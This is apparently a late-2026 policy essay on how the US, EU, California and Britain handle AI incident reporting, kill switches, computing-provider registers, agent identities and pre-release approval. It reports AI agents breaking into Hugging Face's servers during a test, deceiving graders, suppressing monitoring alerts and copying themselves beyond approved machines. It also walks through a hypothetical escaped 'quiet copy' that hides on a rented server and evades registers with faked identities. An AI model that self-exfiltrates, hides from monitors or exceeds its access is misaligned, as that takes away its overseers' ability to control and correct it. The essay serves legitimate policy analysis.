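OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the EU about the Hugging Face breach. Lawyers and advisers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The compliance trainer Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is more doubtful that OpenAI had a duty to report.

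OpenAI did not formally report the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to the news outlet Euractiv and said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that OpenAI judged the Hugging Face breach to be more severe. In late July it said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as that breach, in which agents compromised the platform itself. It described the RubyGems agents as using the site to reach the internet for "benign tasks". OpenAI may also have had less to lose by reporting the Hugging Face breach, because the victim had already made it public.

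OpenAI's description makes the RubyGems case sound milder than it was. The site had to suspend new registrations for four days and remove more than 500 malicious files. The researchers who traced the attack say that the agents also ran their own code on a related site's servers and tried to steal users' login details through an unknown flaw, though it is unclear whether the theft succeeded. This could well be a serious cybersecurity breach on the Commission's reading, but under the narrower wording of Article 3, OpenAI could reasonably argue that four days without new registrations is not "serious harm to property".

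A voluntary report is useful, but it doesn't settle whether the law requires one. Another company could decide not to report the same facts, and the Commission would have to argue in court that a definition written for AI systems covers models in testing.

### Would the quiet copy have to be reported?

The quiet copy would not fall under any of the first three American categories, because nobody was hurt. It fits the fourth better than the Hugging Face breach does, since the model hid its actions from the developer's monitoring and the test wasn't designed to make it hide them. The developer would still have to decide whether the escape demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and could easily conclude that a harmless copy did not.

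In the EU, the Commission would count the escape as self-exfiltration. A signatory to the Code that discovered the copy on 1 March would have until 6 March to report it. A developer could resist by arguing that no listed harm had occurred and that the Act doesn't cover a model it never put on the market.

Neither regime would require a report until the developer found the copy. The company renting out the server might notice the copy first, and in California it could report it through the public portal, but it would have little reason to think that a paying customer was an escaped AI model.

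### California's planned changes

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he wanted advice on making "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* says the proposals under consideration would add events such as the Hugging Face attack to the definition of critical safety incidents.

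The agencies' recommendations appeared on 18 November. They would make more incidents reportable and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), combines wider reporting with a power to order emergency shutdowns, which matters because reports are of limited use to an office that can't act on them.

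None of this is law yet. Four lawmakers have drafted bills that draw on the recommendations, and Newsom plans another executive order in the week of 7 December so that agencies can start preparing before the legislature votes (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Newsom would like a special session so that the new rules could take effect sooner, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably make that decision. Becerra has promised "full incident reporting", which is a very broad term.

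Arnold and Llerena propose that the law require developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody was harmed. They would also stop treating deception and loss of control as necessary conditions for reporting, because both are hard to prove. Instead, developers would report any event that could change what officials believe about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures.

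They mainly argue that the present law gets the order wrong. A developer owes a report only once it knows that an incident shows deception or increased catastrophic risk, but officials often need the report to find out whether it does. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, evidence that the models had tried to deceive the graders emerged only after OpenAI reviewed old test runs with outside help.

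Their own test is also hard to apply, because a company can't easily know what would change an official's mind and may disagree about what counts as unexpected. LawAI would let an agency refine the list through regulations and investigate when a report lacks detail. For the most serious cases, a short list of observable events would be safer than a general standard, because nobody would have to guess at the model's intentions. The list could include model weights leaving approved machines, an agent gaining unauthorised access to an outside computer, and a model disabling its monitoring.

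OpenAI has started to write such triggers for itself. Its new internal procedure will rank events by severity and specify when staff must escalate them. Examples include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting round another company's security. If a developer can define these triggers for its own staff, a legislature can probably write similar ones into a statute.

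OpenAI also says it favours stronger common rules. In its response to California's lawsuit, it offered to work with the attorney general on "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The company has a commercial reason to want such rules, because a developer that discloses its failures currently attracts lawsuits and bad press, while a competitor that keeps quiet may escape both.

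### Near misses and safe harbours

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that preceded SB 53, recommended that developers report adverse events to a government-run system. An article on Mondaq compares this proposal with existing reporting systems in aviation and health care.

OpenAI's timeline suggests that near-miss reports could give the state earlier warning. OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. If the law had required a report within 48 hours, the state would have heard by 7 July. The hacking tests resumed that day, and agents broke into Hugging Face's servers four days later. Under California's current 15-day deadline, a report could have arrived as late as 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

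An earlier report might not have prevented the breach, because California's emergency office had no power to stop the tests and may not have understood the report. But preparing it might have forced somebody senior at OpenAI to look at the evidence. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board at the time.

Aviation shows one way to encourage people to report. Since the 1970s, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and other aviation workers, and it removes names before sharing the lessons. The US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, which gives pilots a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed.

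AI developers currently have an incentive not to report incidents, because their disclosures can be used against them. In his lawsuit, Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents used inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. His use of this evidence is legitimate, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed the risk of making similar disclosures. A law could reduce the problem with a safe harbour, under which the state could not use a prompt and honest report as evidence when seeking penalties.

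The protection should cover the report and not the conduct it describes. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes allegations that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. If a court finds that true, a company should not be able to avoid responsibility by filing a report. Aviation's waiver similarly excludes deliberate violations and crimes. But that waiver relies on individual pilots worrying about their licences. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may care less about a waived penalty than about its reputation, so confidentiality could matter more to it than immunity.

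The 2025 California report also supports a different kind of safe harbour, which protects outside researchers who test AI models without the company's permission. Companies can currently threaten to ban these researchers from their services. Outside researchers can find problems that a developer has missed or chosen not to disclose, but they can't test internal models they can't access.

### The cost of wider reporting

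Wider reporting duties could produce more reports than officials can read. In AISI's cybersecurity exercise of July 2026, agents acted against outsiders in about 8% of runs. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 similar tests would have roughly 800 events to report. The number would be far higher if the law also covered failed attempts to get round a restriction, since OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a common problem in all current frontier models.

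A developer that fears a penalty might report everything, and the authorities could miss an important case among hundreds of trivial ones. The alternative is to divide incidents by urgency. Developers could report within 48 hours any incident that reached an outside computer or in which weights left the company. They could count failed attempts and send the totals every three months with the risk summaries that California already requires. A sudden rise in the totals would be informative even if the individual attempts were not.

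Short deadlines also take people away from handling the emergency. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and was still shutting down the models involved several days later. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a full report once the situation is under control. They also think developers can take longer to report many events like the Hugging Face breach than the most severe ones. In a case of self-replication, though, speed matters more than detail, because each copy can make further copies while the company drafts its report.

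A notice with four items should take little staff time compared with the investigation that any competent company would carry out anyway. A more serious concern is that a company may look less hard for problems if finding one creates legal duties. Arnold and Llerena would counter this by setting minimum testing requirements, so that a developer can't avoid reports by skipping the tests, and by letting companies submit some information in anonymous and combined form.

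Confidentiality is harder to get right, because a full report may contain trade secrets or describe software flaws that criminals could use. OpenAI told the maker of its package service about one flaw on 6 July, and publishing the details before the maker had repaired it would have put the service's other users at risk. These concerns justify delaying publication and removing details, but not keeping the existence of an incident secret for years.

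Too much secrecy would also keep reports from people who could use them. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts were invaluable in analysing the Hugging Face breach, and that some state laws limit how far officials can share companies' assessments of internal models. They want states to pass important findings to the federal government, which has more expertise in national security. The EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries if suitable agreements are in place. Sharing information in these ways could help a warning about a laboratory's escaped model reach the places where its copies might be running.

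## Shutdown orders and copies beyond the developer's reach

Officials need a way to stop a model that has escaped its developer's control. The European Commission can already order a developer to take a model off the market, and lawmakers in Washington and London have proposed stronger powers to shut systems down. Most of these powers work through the developer, which can't switch off a copy running on somebody else's computer. Other proposals are meant to help find such copies by checking who rents computing power or giving each AI agent an identity.

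### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The most detailed shutdown proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If Congress does not, he will be well placed to try again, because the Democrats will control the House from January and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

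The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If a rented processor costs $2.50 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that sum buys about 6 × 10^25 operations, which lies between the EU's threshold and California's. If computing gets cheaper, the same sum will buy more operations, so the threshold would rise while better algorithms were making smaller models more capable. Homeland Security could correct this in the yearly update of definitions that the bill requires.

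A company must also sell access to the system, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' earnings. The bill counts only revenue from the technology itself, whereas California counts a company's revenue from all sources. Read literally, the bill would exempt a company whose only large model came out this year, since the model earned nothing last year. A developer that only lets people download its weights might also be exempt, because a download is not obviously a "hosted service" or anything similar.

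### What a company must be able to do

A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the system from processing requests;
- cut off users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or Homeland Security considers risky;
- shut the system down.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would also have to consider milder options, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

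No law guarantees that the leading companies have these seemingly basic abilities, as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, points out in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. The bill doesn't expressly require companies to practise a shutdown, although the agency's rules could. Practice would matter if models learn to resist shutdown, a concern mentioned in DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

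### Four kinds of incident

Homeland Security could order a company to act only after a "covered incident", which means one of these events outside testing:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
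- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

The damage threshold is a tenth of California's, and the other three kinds of incident require no harm at all.

The concealment provision addresses covert operation more directly than any law in force. It sets no minimum level of seriousness, so an agent's deletion of one embarrassing line from a log would be a covered incident, which the company would have to report within 15 days. The government's response has to be proportionate, which protects companies from a shutdown over a trivial incident but doesn't reduce the number of reports.

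A loss-of-control scenario means the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples: disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own model weights.

The example about weights comes closest to self-replication, but the bill does not mention copying. An agent that engineers use to move weights between servers already has permission to access them, so it could make an extra copy without fitting that example. Officials would then have to show that the agent was pursuing an unintended goal. That could be hard in a case like the Shanghai experiment, where the agents had orders to stay available and copying themselves served that purpose.

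The bill does not mention superintelligence either. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supports the bill but says the risk of extinction needs further work.

### From the order to the appeal

The Secretary of Homeland Security would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If the Homeland Security Secretary determined that a covered incident had occurred, the company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance through an audit, an inspection or technical data.

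Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that supports the bill, describes it as a power to act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill's text is narrower. An emergency order requires an incident that has already happened, and credible risk appears only in the provision on which technical abilities the agency should consider requiring. This limit would often matter less than it seems, because a model that hid something from its monitors would have caused an incident long before anyone got hurt. With a superintelligent system, though, the first incident people notice could come too late for an order to help.

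Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would not get direct access to a developer's servers. The power therefore depends on the company complying. The bill sets penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation, and up to $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. A company that defied an emergency order for a year could owe $7.3 billion. Minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days are exempt.

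A company would have two days to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The bill sets no end date for a shutdown order and no test that a company must pass before restarting its model. The terms for restarting could matter more than the daily penalty to a company whose main product is switched off.

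### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems the breach caused. The breach helped draw attention to the bill but probably did not shape its wording, since the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility.

The bill's exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing" is the main obstacle to covering the breach. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face "during an internal evaluation", according to a company statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. On a simple reading, then, the bill doesn't cover the breach.

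Homeland Security could argue otherwise, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents running commands on another company's servers have left that environment. OpenAI could reply that its agents were still working on the test's tasks, and that "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, need not take place in a controlled environment. The department would have the better argument, since the exclusion presumably exists to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely. But it could spend months defending that argument in court.

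The other obstacle is that the main model involved was unreleased. Broadband Breakfast describes the covered systems as those that companies offer to outsiders, and the sponsors speak of "deployed" models, but the bill's text could be read more broadly. Offering access to outsiders is part of the test for whether the bill covers a company, while the only test for a system is what its computing power would cost. A company covered because of its commercial models might therefore also have to maintain an off switch for its internal ones.

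Congress could settle the question by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. This would also bring the bill closer to the evidence its supporters cite. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, backs the bill partly because models have tried to copy themselves to outside servers. The models did this in controlled tests, which the bill now excludes.

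Even with that change, an order would probably have come too late to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, a week after it ended, and the bill would have given the company until 4 August to report it. The order could still have stopped OpenAI from running further tests.

### The British amendment

The proposed British power would work through the places where AI systems run. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with ControlAI. He told the House of Commons on 2 June 2026 that Britain could not "pull the plug" if an AI system launched a cyberattack or took over the country's data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

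The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would allow regulations that empower a minister to shut down data centres, or AI systems that data centres make available. The minister would not need the developer's help. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line open to the government and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

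Sobel's amendment has a much narrower trigger than the American bill. The AI system must have contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer networks, and that failure must pose a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. The system must also be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A hidden copy with no users doesn't meet that condition, so the minister couldn't shut down the copy or the data centre hosting it.

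The kill switch amendment's wording on superintelligence appears only in a list of topics that ministers would have to cover in six-monthly reports, and it would not prohibit or trigger anything. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* overstates the wording's importance when it says this could become the first legal definition of superintelligence.

MPs debated the amendment alongside many others on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled a similar amendment in the House of Lords in September, so the bill had evidently gone there without the original. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026), adding that blocking models in the UK would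 not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere.

This reasoning is sound for a superintelligence built abroad. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, also thinks one country's switch would do little. But the reasoning is weaker for self-replication, because the government can reach a copy running in a British data centre wherever its developer is.

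The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that detailed rules will follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that ministers would gain broad discretion to inspect and sanction developers anywhere in the world. Neither article mentions a power to shut a model down. Separately, Britain's cybersecurity centre and AISI are considering how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

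### The European Commission's power of recall

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which is already in force, the Commission can request that the developer of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine.

The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk before an incident occurs, but only if its own evaluation of the model has led to a "serious and substantiated concern". It can first open a dialogue with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding.

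The limits of this power come from product law. Withdrawing a product stops its supply, and recalling it takes it back from users. Neither measure fits a model that only its developer uses, or an escaped copy that was never sold. For an internal model, the Commission would have to use its power to demand risk reduction, and the company could argue that the Act doesn't yet apply.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft written for the British Parliament, would also allow action before any incident. A minister could issue an "emergency direction" when a system's abilities in areas such as cyberattack, manipulation or acquiring money approached a level that endangered national security, even if the developer had broken no rule. A direction would last up to six months, and the minister could renew it only after reviewing it and giving Parliament reasons.

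| Power | Status in early December 2026 | Who receives the order | Does it need an incident first? | Can it stop a hidden copy on a rented server? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | US bill in committee | The company selling access to the system | Yes | No |
| Amendment NC12 | Opposed by the British government | The data centre operator, under regulations still to come | Yes, with a catastrophic risk | No, unless many people or essential services use it |
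| Article 93 of the EU AI Act | In force | The developer | No | No |
| Emergency direction in ControlAI's draft | Draft | The system's developer or operator | No | No |

### When the copy runs somewhere else

Suppose the developer in the quiet copy case finds out what happened, and Homeland Security decides that the escape took the model outside the test. Under the American bill, the developer could shut down the original, confirm this to the government and pass the audit while the copy kept running. The server company would not be under a shutdown order, because it doesn't sell access to the model and may not know the copy is there.

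Many server companies would voluntarily switch off the copy once told about it, and police can often get a warrant. The gap in the law matters when a company refuses, reacts slowly or is in another country. In Palisade's demonstration, the copies passed through four countries in under three hours.

A power designed for this situation would apply to whoever controls the machine and take effect within hours. It should also require them to save the server's contents and connection records before switching it off, since these could show where further copies went. The American bill requires the developer to preserve such records, but the developer doesn't hold the records of a rented server.

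All of this assumes that somebody has found the copy.

### Customer checks at computing providers

An escaped model needs processors, and the companies that rent them out could help to find it. Under section 12 of ControlAI's draft bill, a minister would designate "regulated resource providers", giving priority to those that supply a large share of the country's AI computing power. Each provider would keep a register of who its customers were, how much computing power they used and, as far as it knew, what they used it for. The government could inspect this register on request.

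Designated providers would also send the government regular figures on their total capacity and on customers using more than a set share of it. Every provider, designated or not, would have to report any suspicion that someone was using its computers to commit an offence under the act. The offences concern building or running superintelligence, and the act has no separate offence of unauthorised copying.

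This system would probably miss the quiet copy. The register would list the rented server under whatever name the model had given. RepliBench already included the task of faking a selfie and an identity document, and some server companies ask for less than that. One server would be too small a share of capacity to appear in the regular figures. The provider would have little reason for suspicion, since many of its customers pay their bills and run AI models. Even if it guessed the truth, a copy of an ordinary model that does nothing harmful might involve no offence under the act.

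The register would be more useful after discovery. If investigators knew when the weights left the developer's network, they could look for customers who had started renting a suitable machine that day. They could then look for other machines rented by the same customer or with the same payment card. Without a common register, they would have to ask each provider separately and hope it had kept the information.

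Customer checks could also be stricter than those the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. Its draft rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A model using a stolen American identity would have avoided both requirements. The reporting requirement also covered only training, and an escaped copy only needs to run. A rule for self-replication would have to cover domestic customers and look for different signs, such as an account whose holder cannot be reached by phone, or one that receives a hundred-gigabyte file within minutes of opening and starts running it.

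### Giving agents an identity

Another approach is to make AI agents identify themselves, so that one without a valid identity stands out. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that links every agent to a legally responsible person or company. Each agent would carry machine-readable rules, and software would check its actions against them as it worked. The responsible party could revoke the agent's authority, which the paper calls a "legal kill switch".

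Technical identities for AI agents already exist, and Microsoft sells a system that issues them. Blycha and colleagues argue that such tools can prove that an agent exists and has permission to use a computer, but can't establish who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. Their definition of an agent includes any copy that an agent makes of itself, so a copy would need a responsible party too.

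Registering replicas by hand would be impractical because a company that runs a popular model operates thousands of identical copies and starts or stops them as demand changes. Software could instead give every approved copy a digital certificate that expires after a few hours. A copy that escaped would soon be without a valid certificate. If it had taken its original's certificate, the same identity would briefly appear in two places, which a monitoring system could detect.

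The quiet copy would reveal itself this way only if it had to show its certificate. A server company could demand one from every agent that opens an account, but a model that hides from its own developer could also pose as a human customer. Registration works best against agents that need to deal openly with banks, shops and government offices. Blycha and colleagues recommend that organisations admit only registered agents, which would make it harder for an unregistered copy to earn money or sign contracts. This would have little effect on a copy that needed only an inexpensive server.

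Registers would also be incomplete from the start. Blycha and colleagues say that most organisations already have employees using AI agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. An unregistered agent found by investigators would therefore usually be an employee's unapproved assistant rather than an escaped model.

A register of copies would probably work best inside the developer's own network. The developer knows how many copies of an internal model should be running and where, so software can compare that list with the machines actually in use. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for a similar register of devices that store unreleased weights. The chipmaker Nvidia has announced a system that uses separate hardware to quarantine an agent trying to leave its sandbox. Either measure could have exposed the quiet copy as it was leaving, which none of the outside registers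 could do.

A legal duty to register copies would also spare the authorities from having to prove an unintended goal, a catastrophic risk or any harm, because an unregistered copy would be a violation in itself. The law would still have to specify who is liable for that violation when no human chose to make the copy.

### Servers abroad and devices at home

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that "American law does not govern Chinese systems or global systems." He fears that the bill would put American developers at a disadvantage without stopping foreign ones. The bill allows Homeland Security to investigate abroad where other law permits, but not to give orders to a server company in another country. ControlAI's draft is similarly limited, since nobody commits an offence solely through activities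 wholly outside the UK.

The same weakness affects customer checks. If Britain required identity documents and a neighbouring country didn't, a model could rent its server there. Checks in the countries with the most data centres would still help, because the best AI models need powerful machines and only some places have many of them. Anthropic's experiments with ovens and television boxes suggest that smaller models could instead spread across household devices, where no provider keeps a register.

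Another problem for Britain is that it depends on foreign companies for its AI models and much of its cloud computing. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, a British cloud company argues that this dependence limits what a British kill switch could achieve. The company would benefit if customers moved to domestic providers, but its point is fair. A minister in London can shut down a data centre in Britain but not one in Virginia that serves British hospitals.

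### Privacy, cost and the abuse of power

A register of who uses computing power, and for what, contains sensitive information. It could reveal that a newspaper was analysing leaked documents or that a drug company had started researching a new disease. ControlAI's draft allows this information to be used only to enforce the act. This limit guards against casual snooping, but it doesn't protect the register from hackers, which might include an escaped model skilled at cyberattacks.

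A duty to report suspicious customers creates a different privacy problem. A provider that can be penalised for failing to report has good reason to report any customer who seems unusual, and most of these customers will have done nothing wrong. British banks already have a similar duty for money laundering, and the authorities receive hundreds of thousands of reports a year.

The costs would fall unevenly. A company that earns $500 million from a single AI system should be able to afford an off switch. Section 12 would require the most record-keeping from large providers, but even a small one would need someone who could recognise suspicious use. If lawmakers exempted small providers, a model could more easily avoid detection by running on one of their systems. Sobel's amendment would also make data centres involved in AI pay for equipment and exercises, even if no emergency ever came.

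Thierer also warns that a mandatory switch could create a "false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's standard and then doing nothing more. Any minimum standard can have this effect, but that is a weak argument against requiring companies to be able to turn off their own products, because a company that cannot do this falls below any sensible baseline.

His warning about abuse is stronger. In 2010, members of Congress proposed emergency powers over the internet, and the effort failed partly because of fears for free speech. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the same department would decide whether an incident had occurred, issue the order, judge the company's first appeal and set the fine. Since the bill sets no minimum level of seriousness for concealment, officials who wanted a pretext to act against a company could probably find one. The bill does require a proportionate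 response, a report to Congress and access to a court. A time limit like the six months in ControlAI's draft would add protection with little downside, because officials could renew an order that was still necessary.

### When other services depend on the model

Shutting down a widely used model also harms people who had nothing to do with the incident. This happened on a small scale in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

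Lieu's office calls this an awkward use of an export law and presents the bill as a better tool. A graduated order could have disabled Fable 5's hacking abilities and left the rest of the service running. The bill also requires the agency to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. Going back to an earlier version would help many customers, unless both versions had the same fault.

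Closing a data centre is a much blunter measure, because a large one may serve thousands of customers, and a hospital's records could be on the machine next to the escaped copy. A minister would be reluctant to order a closure on uncertain evidence, but any delay would give the copy time to move. Operators could avoid some of this problem if they were able to isolate a single machine within minutes, and the exercises in Sobel's amendment would be a good way to test whether they can.

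## Government testing and approval before release

Under an approval regime, officials or evaluators they trust test a model before release, and the government can block the release. A shutdown order comes later, when the model is already running and may have spread. No law in the United States or the EU imposes an approval regime on general-purpose AI models. But members of Congress have proposed one, and since June 2026 the Trump administration has come close to running one without a statute.

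### How approval differs from disclosure

An approval law has to define which models it covers, such as those above a compute threshold or those a company plans to sell. Officials, or a private body they license, then test the model, and a rule determines which results are good enough for approval. The government also needs the power to refuse approval, with penalties high enough that a company would rather wait than release the model without it. Most countries regulate medicines this way. A company can't sell a new drug until a regulator has accepted its evidence.

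In China, a company must generally pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a chatbot to the public, but the assessment mainly concerns illegal and politically sensitive content.

The laws of California, New York and Illinois rely on disclosure, and none of them lets officials refuse a release. A company could announce that its model copied itself to other servers in half of all tests and release it the same day, as long as the company had told the truth and followed its own safety framework.

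If officials do nothing, a release goes ahead under a disclosure law but has to wait under an approval law. A shortage of staff therefore makes oversight lenient under a disclosure law, whereas under an approval law it delays releases.

The effect of government testing depends on the legal standard for blocking a release. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Tests can show that a model can copy itself across networks, but rarely that a disaster is imminent, so officials would probably have to allow the release of most models that can replicate themselves.

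Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. That is plausible because officials can currently use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes.

### California's vetoed bill

California came close to banning unsafe AI releases in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train (Myrow, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, 2024). Developers would have had to assess each model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audits. The bill also barred them from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and it would have created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to a California legislative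 committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025).

SB 1047 would have let the developer judge for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, so it was not a full approval regime. The state's Attorney General could have sued a company that misjudged the risk. The ban on use also exempted training and evaluation, the stage at which OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face.

The bill divided the industry. Elon Musk supported it, while the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng told Myrow that providers of a general-purpose technology couldn't know what the law required of them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, objected to making data centres monitor customers who might be training large models. Its *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) also predicted that other states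 would follow with different rules.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He also argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also relies on a compute threshold. It dropped SB 1047's ban on unsafe releases and kept mainly the duties to publish and report.

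### Federal policy since June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 shortly before 4 June 2026. Roll Call reported that it set up voluntary reviews by federal agencies so that companies can share new frontier models with the government before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing. It provides for a test but no decision rule and no power to refuse release.

The reviews focus on cybersecurity, so they could reveal that a model is good at breaking into servers, which self-replication often requires. They may miss a model's tendency to mislead its developer.

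Within about two weeks of the order, the government showed that it could block a model anyway. The Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users until later in June. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this limit. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general release.

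The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers this de facto government approval. The inference is reasonable, since OpenAI attributed the delay to the government's request, though the company might have agreed even without the example of Anthropic. This informal system is quick, and OpenAI waited only 12 days. But export controls weren't designed for it, and developers have no published standard to meet. A future administration could also stop making such requests without telling anyone.

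In September the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

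### Four federal bills

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the oldest of the current federal proposals. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. The Energy Department would test these systems, partly through simulated attacks and outside evaluators, and could demand their code, training data and weights. A developer that released a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

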